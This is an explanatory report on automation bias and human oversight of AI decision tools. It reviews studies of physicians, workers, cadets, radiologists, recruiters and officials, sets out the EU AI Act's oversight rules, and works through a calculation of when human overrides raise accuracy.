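Researchers first described automation bias in aviation. *Black Box Warning* recounts that autopilots failed to eliminate crashes, partly because imperfect automated guidance made crews complacent and impaired their decisions. The psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues argued that people who have automated cues are less likely to look for other information or to think hard about what they already have. Doctors have had similar trouble with tools much simpler than language models. In one study, clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, a type of irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases, and 10% of cases ended in unnecessary drug treatment.

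### Physicians and planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 participating physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, using their normal reference sources and, if they wished, recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the participants received unaltered, error-free recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three physicians who did not know which participants had received which advice graded the answers on the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps.

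Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians given error-free advice listed the correct diagnosis first 90.5% of the time, compared with 76.1% for those given flawed advice.

These averages include three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the planted errors did damage only in the cases that contained them, the fall in those cases was about twice the average, or 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, a digest for doctors, only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the loss among those who did was probably larger.

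The physicians had taken a 20-hour course on evaluating a model's output and were free to ignore the model's advice, so such a course is not enough to protect patients from bad advice. It may still have helped, because untrained physicians, whom the trial did not include, might have done even worse.

It also had no group without AI, so the 14 points combine the harm of being misled with the loss of the help that correct advice would have given, with no way to separate the two. A physician who would have missed a diagnosis on her own, and who also misses it after reading wrong advice, lowers her group's score even though the system has done her patient no harm.

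A separate trial gives indirect evidence about the missing group, physicians without AI. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 physicians in Pakistan completed a similar test after training in AI. Those who could consult a language model scored 71.4% per case, and those with only conventional resources scored 42.6%. If physicians without AI would have done as badly on the cases in the planted-error trial, then even half-wrong advice was much better than none. But the two trials tested different physicians, and the cases in the planted-error trial may have been easier, since its group with error-free advice scored 13.5 points higher than the AI users in Pakistan. To learn whether a fallible system does more harm than good, a hospital would have to test all three groups in the same trial.

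### A traffic light for advice

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a possible remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and again three of the six contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. This time both groups received the same flawed advice, but one group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a rating of the recommendation for each case, shown with a coloured traffic light. The researchers derived the rating by averaging ratings from three language models of different families.

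Physicians with the cues scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), though the true benefit could be quite small. The gain is about half the loss in the earlier trial, but the model and the physicians were different, so the comparison doesn't show that the cues undo half of the damage. Qazi and colleagues tested the two cues together, but the traffic light probably accounted for most of the benefit, because a general accuracy figure doesn't show which three cases are wrong.

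The light is an automated judgement, so a physician who becomes suspicious only when it turns red is still deferring to machines, now four instead of one. Checking one model against others helps only if they make different mistakes. The researchers in this trial planted the errors, and other models may spot a planted error much more easily than one they would have made themselves. Before relying on such a light, a hospital should test it on mistakes that its system made unprompted.

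### Checking figures in company reports

In a much larger experiment on a duller task, Beck and colleagues asked 2,784 online workers in the United States to check greenhouse-gas figures against tables from company reports. Each screen showed a table and a figure that an AI system had supposedly taken from it, and the worker had to accept or reject the figure. The researchers had prepared the figures by hand, which let them control the mistakes.

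Every worker checked the same ten tables. The researchers randomly varied whether workers who rejected a figure had to enter the correct one, whether the first three figures were all right or all wrong, and whether the most accurate 10% would earn a bonus. They then measured performance on the remaining seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

The extra effort of supplying a correction made workers reject fewer figures, both wrong and right. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for workers who only had to click, but the gap disappeared when the researchers adjusted for other differences between workers. With this mixture of right and wrong figures, the gain from rejecting fewer right ones roughly offset the harm from accepting more wrong ones, but it might not elsewhere. The Home Office's immigration tool reportedly makes officials explain rejecting a recommendation but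 not accepting one. Whether this leads to worse decisions would depend partly on how often its recommendations are wrong.

The first three figures made no meaningful difference to how people treated the rest. Neither did the bonus.

Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than anything else the researchers measured. A week before the task, 1,230 of the workers had answered a survey about AI and automation. Those who were more favourable to AI accepted more wrong figures and were less accurate, even after adjustment for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent. Because attitudes can't be randomly assigned, enthusiasts may differ from sceptics in other ways, such as how carefully they read. Sceptics also had an advantage in this experiment because more than half of the scored figures were wrong. They rejected more of the correct figures too, so with a system that was right 95% of the time, they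 could easily have been the less accurate group.

Workers caught 82% of figures with a wrong digit or similar slip, and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% when spotting the mistake required understanding the accounting rules.

One more table suggests that automation bias may not explain the other 69%. The suggested figure for this table was correct, but a worker could confirm this only by knowing about two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity. Only 21% judged it correctly, so nearly four in five rejected correct advice. Their mistake came from not understanding the table, not from deferring to the suggestion, and many would presumably have got it wrong without any suggestion. The same may be true of many who accepted the wrong figures. Beck and colleagues regret that they could not include a group without suggestions, which would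 have settled the question.

### Cadets and the public

Kahn and colleagues came closer to the three-group comparison. In May 2025 they gave a task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from a 2022 survey of nine countries who had attended university and were no older than 25. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. An AI system or a human analyst then usually offered an identification, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer. Because they always answered alone first, the researchers could see what each person thought before receiving advice.

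On the easier tasks, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI system's advice in 3.9% of trials, and the public did so in 9.0%. These are percentages of all trials, including those in which the advice was right. Kahn and colleagues estimate that when the advice was wrong, cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and background in AI.

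The researchers suggest that the cadets' education may explain the gap. West Point teaches all its cadets about working with AI, but people don't end up there at random, and the cadets took part three years later, when AI was much more familiar. They were also far better at the task, getting 77% of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52%, barely better than guessing. Someone who is guessing has good reason to follow a system that the researchers describe as extensively tested. The adjustment for practice scores accounts for some of this difference in skill, though five practice aircraft are a rough measure of it.

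The experiment gives little reason to think that either group especially trusted machines. Cadets changed their answers 6.5% of the time after advice from the AI system and 6.1% after advice from a human analyst. For the public, the figures were 12.1% and 11.1%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Cadets sensibly paid more attention to how well tested the adviser was, changing their answers 8.5% of the time for a well-tested adviser and 4.6% for one still in testing. The public hardly distinguished between well-tested advisers and those still in testing.

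Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that aversion was much more common than automation bias. But they seem to have included trials in which the advice matched the cadet's first answer. A cadet who answered correctly, received the same answer from the AI and kept hers would then count as having rejected correct advice. Each cadet did five of the easier tasks, and four of the nine conditions involved AI advice, so 236 cadets should have produced about 524 trials with AI advice. The researchers calculated their percentages from 516, which is nearly all of them. The experiment may well have found some aversion, but probably in much less than 45% of trials.

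### Experts at their own work

Online workers checking emissions tables have little at stake and may know nothing about the subject. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, think this explains much of the evidence for automation bias. Among the studies they reviewed, nine found the bias and four did not. Many of those nine studies paid online workers to do tasks unrelated to their lives, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Others recruited people with medical training but had them label the topics of medical articles. Three of the nine gave experts a realistic task from their own field, and these found much weaker evidence. All four studies that found no bias also gave experts suitable tasks.

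This pattern is plausible because experts are better able to notice mistakes and may care more about the answer. But Ziadeh and Knoche counted studies and did not combine their measurements, and a small study can easily miss a real effect. The studies with online workers also tended to involve predictions about the future, which are harder to check, so some of the difference may come from the task.

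Radiologists reading mammograms are an exception. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to establish the system's credibility. Of the remaining 40, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings after a right suggestion | Correct ratings after a wrong suggestion |
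|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a lot, but even the most experienced radiologists gave the right rating less than half the time after a wrong suggestion. They were doing a task from their own profession, so the review's explanation doesn't apply to them. But like the trial with 44 physicians, this study compares wrong advice with right advice, so the gap includes any help from the right suggestions.

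The setting was also artificial. After ten correct suggestions in a row, a radiologist had some reason to trust the next one, and no patient would suffer if she was careless. She might be more careful at work, or less careful if she had sixty scans to read in a morning.

It is hard to predict from such experiments what happens with a system that is rarely wrong. Experimenters need many system errors to measure how people respond to them, so they plant errors in a third or half of the cases. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, in which people made more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Experiments with frequent system errors could therefore underestimate the share of rare errors that people miss, even if they exaggerate the total harm.

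Evidence from real consultations is scarcer. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised trials of language models in diagnosis have used written cases or structured tasks. One trial in actual clinics, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, looked for signs that doctors were copying a chatbot's assessments. The researchers compared notes from doctors with and without the chatbot's input and could not tell them apart much better than chance. They also found no significant difference in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. These results are evidence against wholesale copying, but they compare averages, which would hardly change if bad suggestions harmed a few patients. The doctors may also have paid little attention to the chatbot, in which case the trial could not show how they treat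 advice they do use.

Other doctors have used good advice too little. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reported a trial with 50 American physicians. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, those with access to a language model had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. In the Pakistani trial that had a group without AI, the model alone also scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it. On those cases, the physicians would have done better, on average, if they had followed the model more often. Teaching doctors to distrust AI in response to the planted-error trial could make this problem worse.

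### Effort, trust and shared responsibility

The simplest explanation of automation bias is that checking a figure takes more effort than accepting it. As this predicts, the workers rejected fewer figures when they had to type in a correction. Those who spent more time on the task were also more accurate after Beck and colleagues adjusted for other differences, although they rejected more correct figures.

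Offering workers a bonus to try harder didn't help, which suggests that lack of effort isn't the only cause of automation bias. But the bonus was only 75 pence, and nine in ten workers would not receive it, so the result is weak evidence about a doctor who could lose her licence. Money also can't help someone who doesn't understand the table, and Beck and colleagues think many of their workers were already doing their best.

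Trust is a separate explanation, because a person can work hard and still assume from the start that the system is right. The link between liking AI and accepting wrong figures fits this explanation, as does the benefit physicians got from the accuracy cues. Language models might make the problem worse because they write fluently. A confidently worded paragraph about a rare disease may seem more reliable than a score alone, though *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this a plausible concern that the studies it identified had not tested directly.

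People may also check less because they feel someone else is responsible. The welfare official may assume that the software company tested the model, while the company assumes that officials will catch the model's mistakes. None of these experiments varied who would have to answer for a mistake, so they can't show how much this feeling reduces checking. An experimenter could easily test this by telling half of the participants that they alone will have to justify each decision to the person it affects, and telling the rest that a colleague will review everything.

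The explanations call for different remedies. If the official lacks time, the office should make checking easier or give her fewer cases. If she overestimates the system, she needs to know its error rates. If she can't read a payroll record, neither remedy will help much.

### Do explanations help?

Results are mixed on whether people catch more mistakes when a system explains its recommendations. Ziadeh and Knoche found some studies in which a description of a model's training data and known weaknesses reduced automation bias, and others in which similar information had no effect. Too much explanation can overload people, who then either accept whatever the system recommends or stop using it.

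An explanation can also make a bad recommendation more persuasive. Counterfactual explanations, like the letter telling the cleaner what income would have kept her payment going, might reduce overreliance or increase it. *When Bias Backfires* (Kuhl and Bush, 2025) cites a clinical study in which counterfactuals reduced overreliance by 21% compared with scores showing how much each factor had counted. The paper's own experiment, in which 294 people played hiring managers, was less encouraging. Participants chose between pairs of candidates, first alone, then with an AI assistant that always favoured men or always favoured women, and then alone again. Some also received a counterfactual, for example, that the assistant would have chosen the other candidate if her education had been better.

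When the candidates were about equally qualified, participants followed the assistant 70% of the time. Either candidate was a reasonable choice in each case, but the choices together amounted to discrimination, and only 8 of the 294 noticed. Afterwards, those who had received no explanations continued to favour the sex the assistant had favoured. Those who had received explanations tended to favour the other sex, which was also unfair, and hardly any of them could have identified the bias they were reacting against.

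Explanations are most likely to help when they make a recommendation quick to check. If a system circles a spot on a scan, a radiologist can look at it and disagree. If an agent reports that the cleaner hid her wages, it could link to the page it relied on, and the official could open it. A list of factors and weights gives her much less to check. But Ziadeh and Knoche mention, in connection with images and long texts, that tired people may look only at what the system has highlighted and miss whatever it left out. The official who opens the payroll record may never reach the employer's letter, so an explanation that prevents an error of commission can cause an error of omission.

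### Deciding before seeing the advice

Another remedy is to have people write down their own answer first. Ziadeh and Knoche report studies in which this led to more appropriate use of AI and more accurate decisions. It may partly explain why so few participants in the aircraft experiment followed wrong advice, since all of them had already committed to an answer.

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), seventy American physicians worked through up to six written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. One group saw the system's analysis before giving their own. The other answered first, using conventional resources, then pasted their answers into the system and could revise them. In both groups, the system could also set out where its analysis and the physician's agreed and differed.

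The physicians who answered first scored 75% before they saw the system's analysis and 82% afterwards. Those who saw it from the start scored 85%. The three-point difference between the groups could be due to chance, and the trial was too small to reliably detect a difference of less than about ten points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, those who saw the analysis from the start scored 8.9 points higher.

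This result is weak evidence against deciding first, because the researchers planted no errors in the system's advice. The system alone did at least as well as the physicians who used it, so anything that made them follow it more closely was likely to raise their scores. Deciding first should be most useful when the system is wrong, and a trial with mostly good advice can't measure that benefit well. The trial did show that advice can do harm. After seeing the analysis, physicians who had answered first improved their diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and made them worse in 12.

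In the trial, the system also tended to repeat the answers that physicians in the second group pasted into it, despite instructions to ignore them while forming its own view. In a sample of 58 cases, the system's list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician had gone first, and 3% of the time when the system had. A physician who saw her own diagnoses repeated might feel reassured by agreement that partly came from her own input. A hospital could avoid this by storing her answer where the system cannot read it until it has produced its own.

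## Human oversight: whether officials correct the systems they supervise

Human oversight means assigning someone to monitor a system and giving her the power to correct, override or stop it. A hospital can choose whether its doctors give their answers before or after the system produces its own, but laws on AI are usually less specific. They require a person who can overrule the system, on the assumption that she will do so when it is wrong. The official in the cleaner's case has that power over the fraud model, and much of the argument for letting public bodies use such models depends on whether officials like her use it well.

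### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act contains one of the most detailed oversight rules. Its text, reproduced with the July 2026 amendments on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it in any particular case, and stop the system safely. If a system identifies people remotely, such as by their faces, at least two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. National or EU law can waive this requirement for policing and border control.

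Article 14 also names automation bias and requires companies to help overseers stay aware that they may trust the output too readily. But people can know about this tendency and still trust the output too much. Even a 20-hour course did not protect the physicians in Pakistan from planted errors.

The European Commission's *Article 26* also places duties on the organisation that uses the system. A welfare office, for example, would have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article specifies how many mistakes these people must catch or how long they should have for each case.

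It is hard to show that oversight has failed. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that overseers must protect fundamental rights as well as accuracy, so they may have no agreed right answer to check against. A hiring tool's developer might think it fair to shortlist men and women in equal proportions, while the employer thinks it fair to ignore sex altogether. It is unclear whether the employer's overseer would have to accept the developer's view. The article also concludes that, for now, expert testimony seems to be the only workable way to prove automation bias, but few people who have just lost a benefit can pay for an expert.

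In December 2026 these duties did not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which became law in July, set a start date of 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as deciding on benefits, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. For older systems, the duties start only when someone significantly changes the design. Older systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. A welfare office that installs its model in November 2027 could use it for more than two and a half years before Article 14 applies. A private employer could use an old hiring tool indefinitely without meeting these duties if its design doesn't change significantly.

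Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard for high-risk systems, on how providers manage quality.

### Green's objection

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that oversight rules can make things worse. He surveyed 41 laws, proposals and official documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, fourteen emphasise officials' discretion to disagree with it, and seven ask for "meaningful" human involvement. His argument applies to all of them, and runs roughly like this:

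1. Governments adopt systems that would otherwise seem too faulty or controversial, because a person will oversee them.
2. People cannot reliably correct such systems.
3. So the systems do much the same harm with an overseer as without one.
4. The overseer reassures the public, and takes the blame when something goes wrong.
5. So oversight rules help faulty systems into use and protect the people who chose them.

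Detroit illustrates the fourth premise. Police there arrested a Black man solely because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective may well have been careless, but the chief was responsible for giving detectives that system.

Green also criticises a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling that let judges consult COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as the score did not determine the sentence. The court upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green argues that a score is pointless if it is never allowed to change a sentence, and that one meant to improve sentences has to change some of them. Even if a score only prompted a judge to reread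 a file, which then justified a different sentence, the sentence would still have changed because of the score.

The defence of oversight rules works better against the first two premises. Article 14 of the AI Act is aimed especially at risks that persist "despite the application of other requirements", so a company can't use an overseer as an excuse for ignoring those requirements. And if nobody could overrule the system, a careful official who read the employer's letter would have no way to restore the cleaner's payment. The power to override is therefore worth having even if officials often use it badly.

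The second premise is also too general. Green himself cites an evaluation of the child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, which found that staff overrode many of its errors. He accepts that better design could improve oversight, and he doesn't want governments to leave decisions to machines. He would require each agency to explain in writing why the system suits the decision and to give evidence that its overseers do their job. The public would have to review and approve both before the agency could use the system. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether agencies should have to test their overseers before relying on them.

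### When an override helps

Suppose a system answers yes-or-no questions and is right with probability *p*. An official reviews every answer. She fixes a share *c* of the wrong answers and spoils a share *f* of the right ones. The accuracy after her review is

*p* + *c*(1 − *p*) − *fp*

so she raises accuracy only if *c*(1 − *p*) is greater than *fp*. If the system is right 90% of the time, *c* must be more than 9 times *f*, because there are nine right answers to spoil for every wrong one to fix. If the system is right 99% of the time, *c* must be more than 99 times *f*.

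The table shows the results for an official who reviews 1,000 answers, corrects half of the system's mistakes and changes 5% of its right answers to wrong ones.

| Accuracy before review | Mistakes she fixes | Right answers she spoils | Accuracy after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 100 of 200 | 40 of 800 | 86% |
| 90% | 50 of 100 | 45 of 900 | 90.5% |
| 99% | 5 of 10 | About 50 of 990 | About 94.5% |

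Her skill is the same in each row, but she improves the weakest system a lot and makes the best one much worse. Even if she caught every mistake the best system made, she would lower its accuracy if she changed more than about 1 in 99 of its right answers to wrong ones.

In simpler terms, more than half of her overrides must be right. An office can check this by investigating a sample of the cases in which officials changed the result, even if it doesn't know how accurate the system is. The sample won't show how many of the system's mistakes officials missed.

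Under some official guidance that Green discusses, a system's decisions should count as solely automated if people agree with it too often. This could make decisions less accurate. Suppose an official has to overrule a 99% accurate system in 50 of 1,000 cases to prove her independence. Only 10 of its answers are wrong, so at least 40 of her overrides will be mistakes.

The relevant accuracy is the system's accuracy on the cases the official reviews. The fraud model in the earlier example classified about 95% of 100,000 claims correctly, but only 900 of its 5,850 flags were right. If the official reviews only the flags, *p* is about 0.15, and she raises accuracy as long as *c* is more than about 0.18 times *f*. Even by deciding each flag with a coin toss, she would on average clear 2,475 honest people and let 450 fraudsters go. She can therefore improve on this model's flags much more easily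 than on the output of a good system that reads scans.

### What the calculation leaves out

The official could raise accuracy further by dismissing every flag unread. The office would then be right about 99% of claims but catch no fraud. Accuracy also counts treating an honest claim as fraudulent and missing a fraudulent one as equally bad.

Suppose a much better model flags 1,000 claims and is right about 900 of them. The official clears 40 of the 100 honest people but also 60 of the 900 fraudsters, so accuracy falls from 90% to 88%. If stopping an honest person's payment is twice as bad as paying a fraudster, she has still done more good than harm, because sparing 40 honest people counts for as much as catching 80 fraudsters, and she cleared only 60. Somebody has to decide how much worse one mistake is than the other, as with the threshold for flagging claims.

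It also matters who benefits from the overrides. An official who corrects mistakes only for people with familiar surnames could raise the office's accuracy while treating other claimants unfairly.

The cleaner may also want someone to read and answer her letter, even if the answer is still no. Green accepts that justice requires human judgement where a decision involves ethical questions or a person's particular circumstances. Whether the cleaner had a "good reason" for reporting late is such a question. But if an official clicks "accept" after twenty seconds, nobody has heard her, whatever the law calls the procedure.

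### Choosing which teacher to dismiss

*Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) reports three experiments in the Netherlands on how people treat a score that conflicts with other evidence. Participants acted as members of a school board who had to let one of three new teachers go. Each teacher had a written evaluation from a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance. The researchers described the score as 95% accurate and told some participants that an algorithm had produced it and others that human experts had. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to choose which to believe.

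| Participants | Followed an algorithm's score | Followed human experts' score |
|---|---|---|
| 605 citizens, February 2020 | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| 904 citizens, March 2020 | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| 1,345 civil servants, February 2021 | 4.8% | 8.6% |

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no automation bias, which they tested as a tendency to follow a machine more readily than an equally good human source. Participants followed a score by dismissing the teacher who had the lowest one. Civil servants followed the algorithm significantly less often than they followed the human experts. Among citizens, the differences were small and could be due to chance.

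The participants may not have judged well. They had been told that the score was 95% accurate, but most of them preferred a few lines by a personnel officer whose accuracy they didn't know. If the score had really been that accurate, many of them may have dismissed the wrong teacher, though there is no way to check because the teachers were invented.

The second and third experiments also tested selective adherence, the tendency to follow algorithmic advice more readily when it matches one's beliefs or stereotypes. For some participants, the teacher with the lowest score had a Moroccan surname, El Amrani, instead of a Dutch one. Among the 792 citizens of Dutch descent, 12.3% followed the score when El Amrani had the lowest score, and 8.6% did when a teacher with a Dutch name had it.

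The evidence for bias is fairly weak. The difference is statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which looks for an effect in the direction the researchers predicted. Nearly all of it came from participants who thought human experts had produced the score. In that group the share rose from 6.2% to 12.9%, while in the algorithm group it rose only from 10.6% to 11.6%. The researchers could not rule out that this contrast was due to chance, so they treat the bias as common to both kinds of advice. But the rise of one percentage point in the algorithm group is, on its own, weak evidence that people use algorithms to confirm their prejudices.

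Civil servants showed the reverse pattern, following the score 5.0% of the time against El Amrani and 8.3% against a teacher with a Dutch name. They took part a few weeks after the Dutch cabinet resigned over the childcare benefits scandal, and many mentioned the scandal in their answers. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think it had made them more alert to discrimination. They also consider that civil servants may have wanted to look unprejudiced in a survey from a panel with links to the government. Both explanations may be true. Civil servants who hadn't known that public bodies use algorithms followed the algorithm 6.9% of the time and the experts 8.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. This supports the idea that the others distrusted algorithms because of news of the scandal, rather than because they worked for the state.

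### Recruiters and lenders

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* reports an experiment by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission. They first had 528 people in Italy and Germany do timed sums and play a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money. They then trained models to predict who would do well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, and the "fair" ones did not. In the summer of 2023, 1,411 personnel and banking professionals each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. Some had a fair model, some a generic one and some no AI. Their pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

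The professionals were as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one, although the researchers had told them that relying on the generic model could lead them to discriminate. The generic model strongly favoured men, and the professionals' oversight did not prevent this discrimination. The fair model reduced gender bias but not nationality bias. Before choosing, Germans had tended to say that they preferred German applicants and Italians that they preferred Italians, and a model that ignored nationality could not stop them from acting on these preferences.

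The EU Policy Lab (2024), the Commission team behind the project, wrote in an earlier summary that overseers "largely ignored AI advice". They may have been as likely to follow one model as the other because they paid little attention to either.

They also had a financial reason to follow the generic model. It was right about 91% of the time in the researchers' tests, compared with about 85% for the fair one, and better predictions meant more pay. In follow-up interviews and workshops, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted, and they asked for better guidance on when to override. An employer that pays recruiters according to how well their hires perform, and also expects them to correct a biased but accurate tool, is asking them to accept lower pay.

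*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) found much stronger effects in a hiring experiment at the University of Washington. In the experiment, 528 people completed 1,526 scenarios, with four minutes for each to read a job description and five résumés and pick three candidates to interview. The researchers matched white and non-white candidates for quality and signalled race through names and membership of student and cultural groups. Without AI, or with recommendations that favoured neither group, participants picked white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured one group, participants picked that group up to 90% of the time.

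Participants also followed recommendations that ran against common stereotypes, such as those favouring non-white candidates for well-paid jobs. Selective adherence does not easily explain this, which suggests that participants mostly let the system choose between candidates who seemed equally good. Under certain conditions, the recommendations influenced even some participants who thought them poor or unimportant. Selection of candidates who did not fit the stereotype rose by 13% when participants first took a test of unconscious associations between race and status. This gain is modest compared with the effect of the recommendations, and recruiters would presumably not take such a test routinely.

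### What happens in real offices

Participants in experiments know that nobody will really lose a job. The evidence from offices is less tidy, but the consequences are real.

From 2014, Polish job centres used a program to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. Counsellors could change a profile, but did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases. They may have been rubber-stamping the program's decisions, but this would also have been about the right number of changes if the program was correct 99% of the time. To find out which, somebody would have had to reassess a sample of people without seeing their profiles.

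American judges, by contrast, often overrule risk scores. Green cites evidence from several places that they frequently detain defendants before trial despite recommendations to release them. Kentucky made such scores mandatory in 2011. According to a study by Megan Stevenson that Alon-Barkat and Busuioc describe, more defendants were released at first, but the increase had almost disappeared within a few years. Judges were also more likely to override a low score for a Black defendant than a similar score for a white one. This is better evidence of selective adherence than the experiment with the teachers, because the judges were making real decisions about whom to jail. It is still observational, so the judges may have been responding partly to something else in the files.

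Judges also get lopsided feedback. A judge will probably hear about it if someone she releases commits a crime, but nobody will ever find out if someone she detains would have caused no trouble. Over the years, she could easily learn to detain too many people.

Green reports that London police officers who were supposed to check a live facial recognition system judged its matches correct at three times the actual rate.

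Allegheny County's staff did better, perhaps because the people screening reports about children had what the caller said as well as the score. But the county makes overriding the score harder than agreeing with it, by requiring a written justification and a supervisor's approval. That may prevent careless overrides, but it may also discourage some good ones.

A field experiment in Peru suggests that an office's data can leave out much useful knowledge. Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026), in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, worked with the country's environmental enforcement agency, which had a large backlog of cases against companies. Managers had always assigned the cases to legal analysts. For the second half of 2023, the agency randomly selected some analysts to receive cases chosen by an algorithm, while managers continued to choose for the rest. Separately, a random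 selection of cases came with suggested dates for finishing each stage. The researchers followed 1,405 cases and 95 analysts.

Analysts finished about 40% of cases on time when managers chose the cases, and the rate was about 5 percentage points lower when the algorithm chose them. Managers had been giving complex cases to experienced analysts, but the algorithm did not match cases to analysts in this way. It had data on how complex each case was and how long it should take, but not on which analysts wrote well or were reliable under pressure. Some of the analysts hadn't been hired when the agency ran it. The suggested dates raised timely completion by about 4 percentage points, mostly for cases that managers had assigned. Neither the algorithm's lists nor the dates had a detectable effect on fines or appeals.

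The algorithm distributed work among staff and made no decisions about citizens. The experiment also compared managers with an algorithm that nobody could overrule, and the dates went to the analysts, so it doesn't show what managers would have done if they had received the algorithm's lists as advice. Ferreira and Cermeño León say that combining the two in this way might produce a different result. But the experiment's result supports keeping people in a process when they know something relevant that the system doesn't.

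### Why the results differ

These studies contradict each other less than their main findings suggest, because they made different comparisons. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc asked whether people follow a machine more than a human expert. Gaudeul and colleagues asked whether people follow a biased machine less than a fair one, and Wilson and colleagues asked whether a biased machine changes whom people choose. Someone who follows machines and human experts equally would show no automation bias by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's measure, but could still discriminate by following biased advice from both.

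The participants also had different evidence. The Dutch school board had a written evaluation that clearly conflicted with the score. In the Washington experiment, the candidates were about equally good, so a participant had little reason to reject any single recommendation, and the discrimination became visible only across many choices. A welfare official would have the same difficulty if her model flagged foreign claimants too often, because each flag could look reasonable on its own. Even a conscientious official can't find that pattern in one file, so somebody has to look for it in the figures for the whole office.

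Experience with the technology probably also matters. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that pilots and doctors, who have long worked with reliable automation, trust it more than people who have hardly used algorithms or have just read about a scandal. They expect officials to defer more as they get used to systems that perform well. Their experiments date from 2020 and 2021, before most officials had used a language model, so their reassuring result may already be out of date.

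### What reviewers need

To improve on a good system, an official has to recognise its mistakes, and general suspicion won't help her do that. A warning that AI is often biased may lead her to overrule more of the system's right answers as well as more of its wrong ones. If *c* and *f* both double, their ratio stays the same, and a review that was lowering accuracy will lower it twice as much. The Dutch civil servants' distrust after the scandal might have had this effect in a real office with a good system.

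Information can raise *c* without raising *f*. An official who can open the employer's letter or call the employer can tell the cleaner's case from a real fraud. If she has only the score and the records used to produce it, she is mostly guessing whether the model weighed those records correctly. The office should therefore direct her to evidence the model didn't have.

She also needs time to use it. Reviewing 5,850 flags takes 585 hours at six minutes each. At an hour each it takes 5,850 hours, or a year's work for three to four full-time officials. An office that budgets six minutes per flag in effect rules out calling the employer. Green adds that checking a system's prediction can be harder than making one's own, so an office shouldn't assume that review will take less time than the work the system replaced.

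Article 26 requires overseers to have authority, which takes more than the technical ability to override a system. An official who must justify every override in writing, but can agree without explanation, will learn that her managers prefer agreement. The office could ask for a sentence of explanation in both cases. It could also stop counting overrides against her in performance reviews and let her suspend a batch of cases when the same mistake keeps appearing.

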